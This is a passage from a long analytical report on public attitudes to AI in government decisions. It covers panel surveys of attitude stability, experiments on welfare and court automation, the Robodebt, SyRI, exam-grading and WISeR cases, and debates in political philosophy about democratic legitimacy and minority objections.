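A gap between groups can last even when individuals' relative positions change. Swiss women were less accepting than men of AI diagnosis in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but acceptance also varied widely among women and among men. If gender were the only lasting influence on people's answers and everything else changed at random between the surveys, the gender gap would look just as persistent. Yet with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points on the five-point scale, a plausible value, the correlation between people's two ratings would be only about 0.03, so a person's 2022 rating would barely predict their 2023 rating.

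The persistent gaps between groups show that something about the groups' situations or outlook keeps producing a difference. A health service can use this to decide whom to consult, but not to work out whether the people who objected last year still object.

### The Finnish panel

In *Self-determination and attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, Bergdahl, Latikka and colleagues (2023) surveyed the same Finnish adults in May–June 2021 and May–June 2022. Of the 1,226 people in the first wave, 828 completed the second. They answered the 20-item GAAIS questionnaire, which measures positive and negative views of AI separately.

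Average attitudes barely changed. On a scale from 1 to 7, positive views went from 4.20 to 4.15 and negative views from 3.80 to 3.74, and neither change was statistically significant. But individuals who came to feel more in control of the technology they used, or more connected to others through it, tended to become more positive about AI. Bergdahl and colleagues describe these feelings as leading to better attitudes, but both changed over the same year, so better attitudes could also have led to these feelings.

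The paper doesn't print the correlation between the two waves, but it does report how far people's answers varied around their own two-wave average: 0.43 points for positive views, compared with a standard deviation of 1.15 across people. If the researchers calculated the first figure as their statistics software normally does, then:

correlation ≈ 1 − 2 × (0.43² ÷ 1.15²) = 0.72

The same calculation gives about 0.66 for negative views. Another common way of calculating variation within people would give 0.86 and 0.83 instead, so these estimates are rough.

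### Correcting for measurement error

Even the true value of such a correlation would understate how stable people are, because noise from careless answers and vague questions shuffles their ranks. If researchers know a questionnaire's reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise, they can estimate the correlation between the underlying attitudes:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability in wave 1 × reliability in wave 2)

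If the observed correlation is 0.60 and reliability is 0.80 in both waves, the corrected correlation is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. If reliability were 0.60, the corrected correlation would be 1, and all of the apparent change would be measurement error. Surveys that ask a single question about AI judges may well have reliability that low, so a modest correlation from one of them would be weak evidence that people had changed their minds.

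The GAAIS was much more reliable in Finland, with reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.93 for positive views and 0.88 in both waves for negative views, so the correction matters less. It raises the lower estimates to about 0.78 and 0.75, and the higher ones to 0.93 and 0.94.

The formula assumes that the noise in one wave is unrelated to the noise in the other. People who always pick high numbers, or who remember last year's answers, break that assumption and make attitudes look more stable than they are. A bad mood on the day of the survey makes attitudes look less stable than they are. It pulls all of a person's answers in the same direction, so the usual measures of reliability count it as part of the attitude, and the correction is too small.

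### How AI compares with politics and religion

Philip Converse argued in the 1960s that most people's political opinions were so inconsistent over time that they hardly counted as opinions. Christopher Achen later showed that much of the inconsistency came from poor measurement. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* (Hatemi and Verhulst, 2015) reviews this dispute and reports ten-year stability figures, corrected for measurement error, for Australian twins and their siblings.

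The last column of the table gives each correlation as the chance that someone who ranked in the lower half in the first survey is still there in the second, assuming attitudes follow a bell curve. If the two rankings were unrelated, that chance would be 50%.

| Attitude | People | Time between surveys | Corrected correlation | Chance of staying in the lower half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General views of AI | Finnish adults, 2021–2022 | 1 year | 0.75 to 0.94, estimated | 77% to 89% |
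| Religious attitudes | Australian adults, 1980–1990 | About 10 years | 0.84 | 82% |
| Social ideology | Australian adults, 1980–1990 | About 10 years | 0.82 | 80% |
| Social ideology | Australians first surveyed at 16 to 19, 1998 to 2008–2009 | About 10 years | 0.52 | 67% |

In the adult study, social ideology meant views on abortion, divorce, birth control and working mothers. Almost half of the adults changed their marital status, had children, or changed jobs or education during the decade, yet they stayed in nearly the same order when ranked by their attitudes. The low figure for the younger group is partly due to a change of questionnaire, but Hatemi and Verhulst also cite earlier research in which attitudes became more stable with age. That would fit the large swings among young Americans in the Gallup surveys.

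Finnish attitudes to AI were about as stable over one year as Australian attitudes to religion were over ten. That is much weaker stability, though how much weaker depends on what caused the changes. If attitudes to AI drift steadily, a correlation of 0.75 after one year falls to 0.56 after two (0.75 × 0.75) and 0.06 after ten. If each person instead has a settled view and moves temporarily around it, the correlation could stay near 0.75 for a decade. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with two survey waves, but they can with a third, because the correlation between the first and third would be about 0.56 with steady drift and about 0.75 with a settled view.

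Both Finnish surveys also took place before ChatGPT was released, so they show how stable people's attitudes were over a fairly quiet year, when most had little reason to reconsider. Churches, families and habits help keep religious attitudes stable, whereas AI itself has changed enormously since 2022.

### The missing evidence on moral decisions

The Finnish figures concern general views of AI. Nobody appears to have published a figure for how stable people's views are on AI in courts, benefits offices or hospital wards. The closest evidence is indirect. A group of German students gave consistent answers to a general questionnaire a month apart, and Americans who objected to AI on moral grounds used it less up to 573 days later.

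Several newer panels could fill the gap. *A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI* (2025) followed 1,226 people in Finland from 2021 to 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release. The survey covered 12 areas, including medicine, the defence forces, recruitment and political decision-making. The study examines why people's attitudes differ and change. For instance, people who felt more in control of their lives were more favourable to AI in medicine and defence. The same data could show whether the people who opposed AI in political decisions in 2021 still opposed it in 2024.

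The Dutch research consortium AlgoSoc has the most promising data on courts. It interviewed about 4,000 people in each of five waves between March 2024 and May 2026 about algorithms in health, justice and the media. *Public Values in the Algorithmic Society Longitudinal Panel Survey* (2024) describes a plan for six waves. With that many, researchers could distinguish views that are steadily changing from settled views that vary temporarily. All of the interviews took place after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show who changed position because of it.

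Other panel studies are less directly about moral decisions. WorkAI (2026) re-interviewed 1,437 Finnish workers between February and April 2026 about AI in their working lives. *The Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)* presents a questionnaire that describes particular AI applications and is short enough for large household panels. Adding a description of AI in benefits decisions would take little effort.

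Panels also lose people, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) describes an American panel, made up mainly of AI users, that shrank from 1,007 people to 514 between September 2024 and July 2025. The share who used AI rose from 76% to 89%, even though the number of users fell from about 766 to 459, because the number of non-users fell more steeply, from about 241 to 55. The share may have risen partly because some non-users took up AI and partly because others left the study.

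If mainly objectors drop out of a panel study, resistance will seem to soften. This may have happened in *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a small interview study of AI in museums that shrank from 23 participants in 2023 to 19 in 2026. Both of its collection researchers dropped out, and one of them had been among the strongest resisters. The study also notes that the yearly interviews may have changed the people who stayed, by prompting them to pay more attention to AI and to present their views as a story of personal growth.

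## Public-sector decisions: survey experiments and systems in use

A government can't tell from people's general attitudes to AI, even lasting ones, which version of a system they would accept. A benefits office can choose how accurate its software must be, whether an official checks the results and how claimants can appeal. Researchers have tested several of these choices in survey experiments, and courts and official inquiries have examined some of the systems governments built.

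### Accuracy, cost and human involvement

In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked 2,143 people in the United Kingdom to compare ways of processing applications for work visas and parking permits. The survey ran from 19 to 23 December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT's release. In each round, respondents picked the system they preferred from two that varied at random in six features. The researchers measured each feature's effect with the same statistic as the Moral Machine study.

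Half of the respondents read that parking permits depended on where people lived, which left officials little discretion. The other half read that permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot of discretion. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in a system's chance of being chosen in the comparison.

| Change in the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
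|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the algorithm's decisions are correct, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Applicants cannot appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Details of the algorithm are unavailable | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision, not none of it | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy, cost and appeals all mattered more to respondents than human involvement. The right to appeal mattered more than a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90%, which added only 4 to 8 points. More human involvement did little to make up for a system's other faults. Where officials had a lot of discretion, respondents seemed to prefer giving them 25% of the decision rather than 75%, but the evidence for this is weak.

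The size of these effects depends on the options the researchers offered. A choice between 95% and 99% accuracy would probably have made accuracy look less important. The experiment may also have understated the value of human involvement. An administrator processed the application even when the algorithm made "100% of the decision", so no option removed people entirely. It is also unclear what an official who makes 25% of a decision would do.

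### Appeals, explanations and warnings

In the American experiment *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, 1,213 adults judged proposals for government algorithms that varied in nine features. Participants were more accepting of algorithms when the people affected received notice, an explanation and a chance to be heard, and when a human took part in the decision.

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, found no such benefit from a right of appeal. In September 2022 they surveyed 1,462 people in the United Kingdom, about half of whom received Universal Credit, a welfare payment for people on low incomes. Participants rated whether they preferred a public servant or an AI program to handle an application, on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 was the strongest preference for the AI.

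When the AI was no faster than a public servant and wrongly refused no more people, the average answer was 45.4, which is evidence of a slight average aversion to AI. The standard deviation was 28.7, so many people had much stronger preferences in one direction or the other. Participants were willing to accept about five percentage points more wrongful refusals for a decision a week sooner. Telling some participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant made no reliable difference to their preferences, even though they believed it.

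Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested the opposite message, that people would find it hard to challenge an AI's decisions. Their 1,198 British participants each read three descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare and bail. Some versions described human officials, and others an AI that handled routine tasks and brought practical benefits. The rest described the same benefits but added a warning that the government would become dependent on the AI, that the AI's decisions would be hard to contest, or that its workings would be opaque.

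Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. But it also raised people's sense of having lost control over government decisions from 4.14 to about 4.5. Reading any of the warnings raised that sense to about 5.4 and lowered trust below its level in the human version. Between 66% and 71% of those who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

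People may already expect to be able to appeal against government decisions, which could explain these results. Promising an appeal would then add little, while ruling one out would shock them. It may also matter that Horvath and colleagues' respondents saw systems with and without appeals side by side, whereas those in the welfare experiment saw only one version. Similarly, Bigman and Gray found that a medical computer's success rate affected people's choices but not their separate ratings of it.

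Wuttke and colleagues' experiment also included no similar warnings about human officials, whose decisions can be just as hard to understand or challenge. Participants may therefore have been reacting partly to bad news about government, not just to AI.

### Advice or the final decision

*When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?* (Raviv, 2025) reports experiments in a national American survey. People accepted algorithms more readily when the algorithms assisted human decision-makers than when they replaced them.

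But even AI advice can make a decision seem less democratic. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) asked 1,205 Germans about wind turbine sites being chosen either by human decision-makers alone or with AI support. The survey predates January 2024, when the journal received the paper. Respondents thought citizens' views counted slightly more when humans decided alone, but they saw no difference in how fair the process was or how good its results were. Describing the energy supply as a matter of national security did not make them more favourable to AI.

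Two of the three researchers had found much the same in April 2019, when 572 members of a German online panel read about ways to divide up the European Union's budget. On five-point scales, they rated an AI that decided alone about 0.35 points lower than politicians for the fairness and suitability of the process, and 0.49 points lower for citizens' influence. When politicians made the final decision based on an AI's suggestions, respondents rated the process as fair as when politicians decided without AI, but still rated citizens' influence 0.26 points lower. Politicians deciding alone scored only 1.9 out of 5 for citizens' influence. Many respondents evidently felt that they already had little say and would have even less with AI.

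*Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) compared attitudes to AI performing simple and complex tasks. It used an ordinary survey, not an experiment, and had usable answers from 987 people in the United Kingdom and 2,157 in Japan in November 2024. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 2.72 in the United Kingdom and 3.08 in Japan for simple routine tasks, and 2.23 and 2.75 respectively for complex tasks.

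The survey didn't define "complex", so some people may have pictured an AI judging a disability claim and others a tax calculation. If the two samples were the same size, the gap between the countries would account for about 2% of the variation for simple tasks and 4% to 5% for complex ones. So, like the larger cross-national surveys, this one found far more disagreement within countries than between them.

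### AI in criminal courts

Courts are particularly difficult because people want judges both to treat like cases alike and to understand the defendant, and these aims can conflict. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* (Schenk, 2025) reports an experiment that tested both qualities, in which 793 university students in Switzerland judged whether it was permissible to use AI to decide criminal cases.

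Both consistency and empathy affected the students' judgements. Empathy mattered more to those who placed a high value on social solidarity and contact with other people, which made them especially sceptical of AI in this role. A justice ministry that advertised its system's consistency might therefore persuade some people without addressing others' main concern. Students are younger and more educated than most people whom criminal courts sentence, so the wider population might weigh the two concerns differently.

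### Whether safeguards win over objectors

A safeguard can raise average support by changing objectors' minds or by reassuring people who were undecided. Horvath and colleagues provide some evidence on which of these happens. Before the experiment, they asked respondents whether they would rather use a smartphone app or deal with an official for tasks such as applying for a passport. People who preferred officials chose a visa system 47% of the time when the algorithm made the whole decision and 54% of the time when officials made three quarters of it. People who preferred apps were largely indifferent to how much humans were involved.

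Human involvement appealed most to the people who were least comfortable with technology, but there was no reliable difference of this kind for parking permits. Someone who likes to phone the council also isn't necessarily opposed to AI. Every option in the experiment used AI, and a respondent who would have refused both systems still had to pick one. Choosing the one with more human involvement would have looked like acceptance.

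The welfare experiments compared benefit claimants with non-claimants. In February 2022, in a sample of 987 Americans that matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity, claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to let an AI handle applications. In the British survey the gap was 5.7 points. Only about a fifth of the American sample were claimants, so the overall average was about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points above the claimants'. A government that designed its system around the overall average would mostly be following the preferences of people who don't claim benefits.

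People who weren't claiming benefits overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the American survey and 4.2 in the British one, even though the British participants could earn a small bonus for accurate guesses. Those who had claimed benefits before, or knew someone who had, weren't reliably more accurate.

A third survey, of 800 Americans in December 2024, suggests that the misunderstanding is about speed. Claimants gave it only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, though both groups cared a great deal about wrongful refusals. The usual argument for automating benefits, that decisions will be faster, therefore seems to appeal less to claimants than to the rest of the public.

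Evidence that a system works well may not persuade objectors, because people's attitudes affect how they read it. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, ran two experiments in Germany in which people interpreted simple statistics on how well AI performed with parking permits, self-driving cars and predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend. On all three topics, people were more likely to read the figures correctly when the figures supported their existing attitude to AI. This affects enthusiasts too, who may fail to notice that a system performs badly.

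An American field experiment that began in February 2023 offers more encouraging evidence that people are willing to learn. Either an algorithm or a human assigned tasks to more than 1,500 online workers, some of whom read expert comments about AI's benefits or dangers. Those workers' support for AI in public policy moved in the direction of what they had read, even when it contradicted their earlier views, and the change was still visible days later. Whether an algorithm or a human assigned the task made no detectable difference. This result is compatible with the earlier one, since people can misread some unwelcome evidence and still change their minds a little. But a small shift among sceptics doesn't show that they came to accept AI in a particular decision.

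Attitudes to AI in general explain only part of the variation in support for using it in government. Pickering and colleagues modelled support for using AI in complex tasks. Adding people's fear of AI, belief in its benefits and confidence in using it to the model raised the share of variation explained from 9% to 27% in the United Kingdom and from 7% to 19% in Japan. A better test of safeguards would identify people who reject AI in a given decision, offer them a safeguard and ask whether they still reject it.

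### England's exam grades

Systems in use show what people object to when the consequences are real. In 2020, school exams in England were cancelled because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a formula to set grades for A-levels, which decide most university places. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. For most classes, the formula then calculated how many of each grade the school should receive, mainly from its recent results and its students' earlier attainment, and assigned the grades in rank order. A talented student could lose a top grade because their school had rarely produced them.

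When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Students protested, and many pointed out that the method favoured small classes, which are common in private schools, because it gave teachers' predictions more weight in those classes. Four days later the government let students keep the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one. Pickering and colleagues cite the episode as an example of how quickly a government may have to retreat when people think a system violates equality.

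The "algorithm" that protesters blamed was a statistical formula that people had designed, and it did not learn from data as modern AI does. The remedy is also weak evidence of whether students objected to a machine having authority over them. Nobody had to give up a higher calculated grade to get a human judgement, so accepting the teachers' grade was just a way to get a better result.

### Australia's Robodebt

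Robodebt was an Australian scheme, introduced in 2015 and expanded the next year, to recover benefits that the government believed it had overpaid. It used an even simpler calculation. Computers divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits.

Suppose a woman was unemployed for the first half of a year and earned A$2,000 a fortnight in the second half. Her income for the year would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she spent on benefits, when she had truthfully reported earning nothing. The government would then demand that she repay money or prove her real earnings, sometimes from years earlier. Before the scheme, officials had usually investigated such mismatches themselves.

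Recipients, legal aid lawyers and welfare organisations objected that many of the debts were false and that the government had no legal right to claim them. In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaged income was invalid, and in May 2020 it promised refunds. In 2021, the Federal Court judge who approved a class action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

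Most of this opposition was not to machine authority, since the averaging would have been just as wrong if clerks had done it by hand. But removing officials from the investigation made matters worse, because they might have noticed that the debts made no sense. The Royal Commission called for a clear way to seek review, public explanations in plain language of how automated decisions work, and algorithms that independent experts could inspect, but it didn't recommend a ban on automation.

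### The Dutch SyRI judgment

SyRI was a Dutch system for detecting possible benefit and tax fraud. It combined personal data from several government bodies and used a risk model to pick out people for investigation. Officials then decided what to do about each person, so the system didn't stop anyone's benefits by itself. The government used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods.

Civil rights organisations, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state over SyRI. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But the state had kept the risk model secret, so the court could not check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI.

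The secrecy also makes it impossible to tell whether SyRI was AI in the modern sense. The state told the court that SyRI was not a self-learning system, but the judges could not verify this.

The judgment was about secrecy and privacy, and the court might have allowed a more open system with better safeguards. Some of the claimants may have objected more fundamentally to letting software judge who looks suspicious. But claimants use the arguments most likely to win, and they had a better chance with privacy law than with a general complaint about machines.

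### AI reviews in American Medicare

In January 2026, the US government began a trial called WISeR in six states within Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Private companies use AI to help review whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as some nerve stimulators and knee operations. The rules require a qualified clinician to make any decision to refuse payment.

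Doctors' organisations and members of Congress objected that the trial could delay or deny necessary care. They were particularly concerned that the companies each receive a share of what Medicare saves. The government replied that clinicians would make the final decisions, and went ahead with the trial.

That safeguard addresses the objection that a machine should never refuse someone treatment, at least if the clinicians have enough time and independence to disagree with the AI. But the companies still have a financial interest in refusals. An opponent of the trial might accept the same AI if the government paid the companies a flat fee.

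| System | What it did | Technology | Main objections | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades, 2020 | Calculated students' grades | Statistical formula | Unfairness to individuals and to some schools | Let students keep the higher grade |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Calculated debts from averaged income | Simple arithmetic | False and unlawful debts | Ended the scheme and gave refunds |
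| SyRI, until 2020 | Selected people for fraud investigations | Secret risk model | Secrecy and invasion of privacy | Stopped using it after losing in court |
| WISeR, from 2026 | Helps review requests for treatment | AI, with clinicians responsible for refusals | Wrongful refusals and financial incentives | Went ahead |

### What protests can measure

None of these cases shows how many people reject machine authority on principle. When a system fails, people who would have welcomed one that worked protest alongside people who think machines should never decide, and both groups may use the same slogans and make the same demands.

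Opposition to a system in use can be much higher or lower than the share of people who object to it on principle. In a made-up example, 10% of the population objects to automated benefits decisions on principle, 60% objects only if the system makes serious mistakes, and 30% doesn't mind either way. After a scandal, up to 70% might oppose the system. If the system worked well and only one person in five knew about it, opposition might be just 2%, assuming that principled objectors were as likely as anyone else to know.

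Official complaint figures have the same limitation. According to Dong and colleagues' description of its 2019–2020 annual report, the Australian government agency had automated the processing of most claims and had received 276,589 feedback contacts. Of these, 32.1% concerned dissatisfaction with a decision, outcome or payment. That category included people who had waited too long as well as people whose claims the agency had refused. Readers cannot tell from it which claimants wanted a human to decide on principle, or which were angry about a human's mistake.

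Failures can still create lasting objections. Someone who received a false debt notice in 2017 may never again accept an automated decision about her benefits, however accurate the system becomes. Her objection began with an error, but researchers who asked whether better results would change her mind could classify it as principled. To find out whether she had objected before the error, they would need to have asked her before the notice arrived.

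### Systems people don't know about

A lack of protest is just as hard to interpret, because people can't object to a system they have never heard of. The law behind SyRI didn't require the government to tell people that it had analysed their data or marked them as a risk. Someone in a targeted neighbourhood might never have complained about a system they would have strongly opposed had they known about it.

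Awareness of AI in welfare is low in Britain too. In a survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, fewer than one person in five had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits. About nine in ten knew of driverless cars and of facial recognition in policing. The lack of a large public campaign against AI in benefits offices is therefore poor evidence that people accept it.

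Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 17,000 people in 16 mostly rich democracies and found that opinions on algorithmic government were divided.

Even people who know about a system may keep quiet because they see no alternative. Raviv, quoted by Columbia University, describes citizens as people who live with algorithmic decisions "but have no option to opt out". A claimant who needs money for rent will probably submit the form even if she objects to the software that processes it.

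### How many people ask for a human

The clearest evidence would come from services that let people choose a human decision over an AI one and record how many do. No government appears to have published such figures for courts or benefits offices. Surveys record what people say they want, which may be quite different from what they would ask for when using a service.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports answers from more than a thousand people in several parts of the world. Among those who used AI at work every day, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake. This shows strong support for human help after an error, but it doesn't show that 94% would want a human to decide in the first place. The figure also covers only people who already used AI a great deal.

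In the same survey, respondents trusted family doctors most and AI chatbots second, with elected representatives and civil servants near the bottom. 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. People who trust a chatbot more than a benefits officer may still want the officer available when something goes wrong.

Counting real requests for a human would be an improvement, but the count would depend on when and how the service offered the option. Many people who ask for a human after a refusal want another chance at a better answer. People whose applications were approved don't have that reason to ask, even if they dislike automated decisions. Few people will ask if the offer is hidden at the bottom of a letter, and few who need money urgently will ask if involving a human adds six weeks to the wait.

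A benefits office could get a more useful figure by letting claimants choose between an official and an AI before anyone knows the result, with the same waiting time and right of appeal for both. It would also have to tell claimants how accurate each decision-maker was. If some still chose the official when the AI was at least as accurate, the office could ask them why, and offer the same choice at their next claim to see whether they chose the official again.

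## Whether a lasting minority objection weakens democratic legitimacy

Suppose a benefits office lets claimants choose between an official and an AI, and some always pick the official. The office then withdraws the choice to save money. Whether those claimants have a real grievance against the government or have only lost a political argument depends on what gives a government the right to make binding decisions, and political philosophers disagree about that.

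### Being accepted and deserving acceptance

Social scientists who follow the sociologist Max Weber call a government legitimate if its people believe it has the right to rule. Philosophers usually ask whether it actually has that right, whatever people believe. Democratic legitimacy, understood as a right to have decisions accepted as binding, is legitimacy in the philosophers' sense.

Approval surveys measure only whether people believe a decision-maker has the right to decide, which can be a poor guide to whether it has that right. People in less democratic countries approve of AI more, but an unexplained refusal of benefits is no easier to justify there. Conversely, a court that frees a hated defendant for lack of evidence may do the right thing and lose the public's confidence.

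Objections can still bear on whether a decision is justified. They may point to a real defect, as the complaints about Australia's false welfare debts did. Some philosophers also think that certain objections take away the government's right to decide, even if the system works well.

### A lawful vote and good results

The simplest defence of the benefits office is that elected representatives authorised its system and the system works well. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes an influential case for deferring to the vote. He argues that people disagree about justice but still need common rules, and that majority voting respects them by giving each person's view equal weight. The losers have to obey, but they can campaign and vote again. On this view, it matters little how strongly the objectors feel or whether they are the same people every year.

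Aziz Huq, an American legal scholar, puts more weight on results. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq examined possible justifications for a right to a human decision and found each inadequate. He would instead give people a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Someone treated unfairly by a machine could usually ask a court for a better machine, but not for a human replacement.

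But people often dispute what counts as a good result, and the vote may have authorised very little. Legislators may approve the "modernisation" of benefits and leave an agency or contractor to choose the error rates, and voters can't meaningfully approve a risk model that their government keeps secret.

Most voters will never be subject to the AI system's decisions. A majority that imposes a procedure mainly on other people has a weaker claim to deference than one that will also live under it.

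### Reasons that everyone could accept

John Rawls set a stricter standard in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that because the state can force people to obey, it should use its power under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. For Rawls, reasonable citizens are willing to live by fair terms that others could also accept, and recognise that sincere, intelligent people will disagree about religion and morality. A state that justified its prison sentences by quoting scripture would fail this test even if most citizens shared the religion.

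In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund uses a similar standard to explain why knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may know which medicine a patient needs, but she may not force him to take it. Some citizens may be wiser about politics than others, but reasonable people could reject any claim about who they are. By the same reasoning, an AI's high success rate is a good reason to consult it but doesn't by itself give it the right to decide.

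Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, applies this idea to algorithms. He argues that a government should be able to defend its system with reasons that all reasonable people could accept. Explaining the system isn't enough, because people will reasonably disagree about whether the explanation justifies it. Suppose a fraud model marks a claimant as a risk partly because of her postcode. The agency could say that postcodes improve its predictions, but she could reasonably answer that her neighbours' behaviour is no reason to suspect her.

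Rawls meant his test mainly for constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, so it applies more clearly to prison sentences than to parking permits. Human decision-making also has to pass the test. If officials wrongly refuse twice as many claims as an AI would, the people wrongly refused could reasonably reject a rule that only humans may decide. When every option faces a reasonable objection, the state still has to choose, and a vote may be the fairest way to do so.

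### Someone who can answer for the decision

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher adapts Estlund's argument to rule by algorithm. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if citizens can understand and participate in them. Governments' growing reliance on algorithms that people can't follow therefore threatens legitimacy, even if the results are good and the government protects everyone's data.

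Danaher considers two responses. Governments could resist such systems by limiting their use, or accommodate them by finding ways for people to keep up with what the systems do. He doubts that either would work without endangering other things people value.

But hidden reasoning doesn't always make a decision illegitimate. English juries give no reasons for their verdicts, and nobody can inspect a judge's brain. Opacity may be wrong only because of its consequences, such as leaving a claimant unable to find a mistake in her case, show that the system discriminates or prepare an appeal. An agency that made sure she could do these things would meet much of Danaher's concern, even if nobody could trace the system's calculation.

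Modern AI complicates the matter because it can write the reasons itself. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses a plan for contested unemployment claims in Nevada. An AI would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and supply its analysis. A human referee would review the recommendation and could sign it.

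The claimant would receive reasons, but those reasons might not describe how the AI reached its recommendation, and perhaps nobody would have weighed the evidence the way they describe. Human officials also invent justifications after the fact. But an official who has worked through the evidence can answer questions about it and change her mind, which a referee who has only skimmed the AI's draft can't do very well.

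### Is "no machine should judge me" a reasonable objection?

A court rightly ignores a defendant who objects to a judge's race, because the objection denies the judge equal standing as a citizen, but objecting to a machine wrongs nobody in this way. Noema's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* also finds wariness of automated decisions in European data protection law and in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document from 2022, so this wariness is more than a private quirk.

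A prisoner can also defend his objection in terms that people of any religion or none can understand. His freedom is at stake, so he wants someone to listen to him, consider what the forms left out and take responsibility for the result. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the argument that machines must be an improvement because human decisions are so flawed. They say people who argue this overlook the special moral and emotional considerations in deciding about people.

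On the other hand, a government could provide a hearing, discretion and a responsible official and still use a machine. If the prisoner had all these and still refused, his objection would rest on the belief that only a human mind may judge a human being. Like a religious conviction, that belief may be sincere and deserve respect, but it depends on views about minds and dignity that other reasonable people reject. Introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's essay, Michael Inzlicht writes that she accepts that moral opposition to AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people come to moralise things.

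A woman whom officials have repeatedly mistreated because of her race might hold the opposite conviction, that no human should judge her. Others can understand her reasons at least as easily as the prisoner's, and a government can't make both preferences the general rule.

Objectors can reply that the burden of proof falls on the state, which must justify its power to the people it coerces. That is true, but the state may be able to meet this burden by showing that its system is fairer and more accurate and leaves a person answerable for the result. The demand that a person hear the case and answer for the outcome therefore seems reasonable, and the state should meet it. The further demand that no machine help weigh the case is closer to a private conviction. It gives the state a reason to accommodate objectors where this doesn't harm others, but no duty to abandon the system.

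A lasting minority objection is not enough to establish a new human right. Shany (2023) examines the proposed right to a human decision and identifies three things that have justified new human rights in the past: moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. A committed minority can make the moral claim but can't supply the broad support. However, these criteria mostly describe how other rights came to be recognized, so failing to meet them doesn't prove that the minority is wrong.

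### Whether the same people always lose

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that democracy has authority because it publicly treats everyone's interests as equally important. A group that loses nearly every vote therefore has a special complaint, because its members have equal votes but live under laws that hardly ever reflect their interests. Christiano thinks this weakens democracy's authority over them. An example would be an Indigenous people whom the rest of the population always outvotes. The complaint depends heavily on whether the minority's objection lasts.

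People who object to AI could form such a group only if the same people objected in one service after another. If 30% of a population rejects AI in courts, 30% in benefits offices and 30% in hospitals, those could be different people in each case.

| How attitudes to the three services are related | Object in all three | Object in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 3% | 66% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | About 10% | About 53% |
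| The same people object each time | 30% | 30% |

The middle row assumes that attitudes follow a bell curve and are correlated about as strongly as Germans' attitudes to AI in healthcare and in education. The single factor behind Americans' moral opposition to AI also suggests a good deal of overlap. If views of AI in moral roles are related in the same way, about one person in ten would lose every time, and another four in ten would lose once or twice.

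Nobody has yet shown whether the same people make up that core from year to year. Even a stable core would not be a persistent minority in Christiano's sense, since its members might lose on AI but win on taxes, schools and housing.

The complaint is strongest where objections to AI coincide with other disadvantages. Benefit claimants are less willing than others to let an AI handle applications, and Black people in Britain are more worried about facial recognition in policing. Many people in these groups may have lost other arguments about how the state treats them, and these systems affect them most. A well-paid professional who has disliked AI for decades, but seldom deals with a benefits office and usually gets his way in politics, has a much weaker complaint.

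### Strong objections and mild approval

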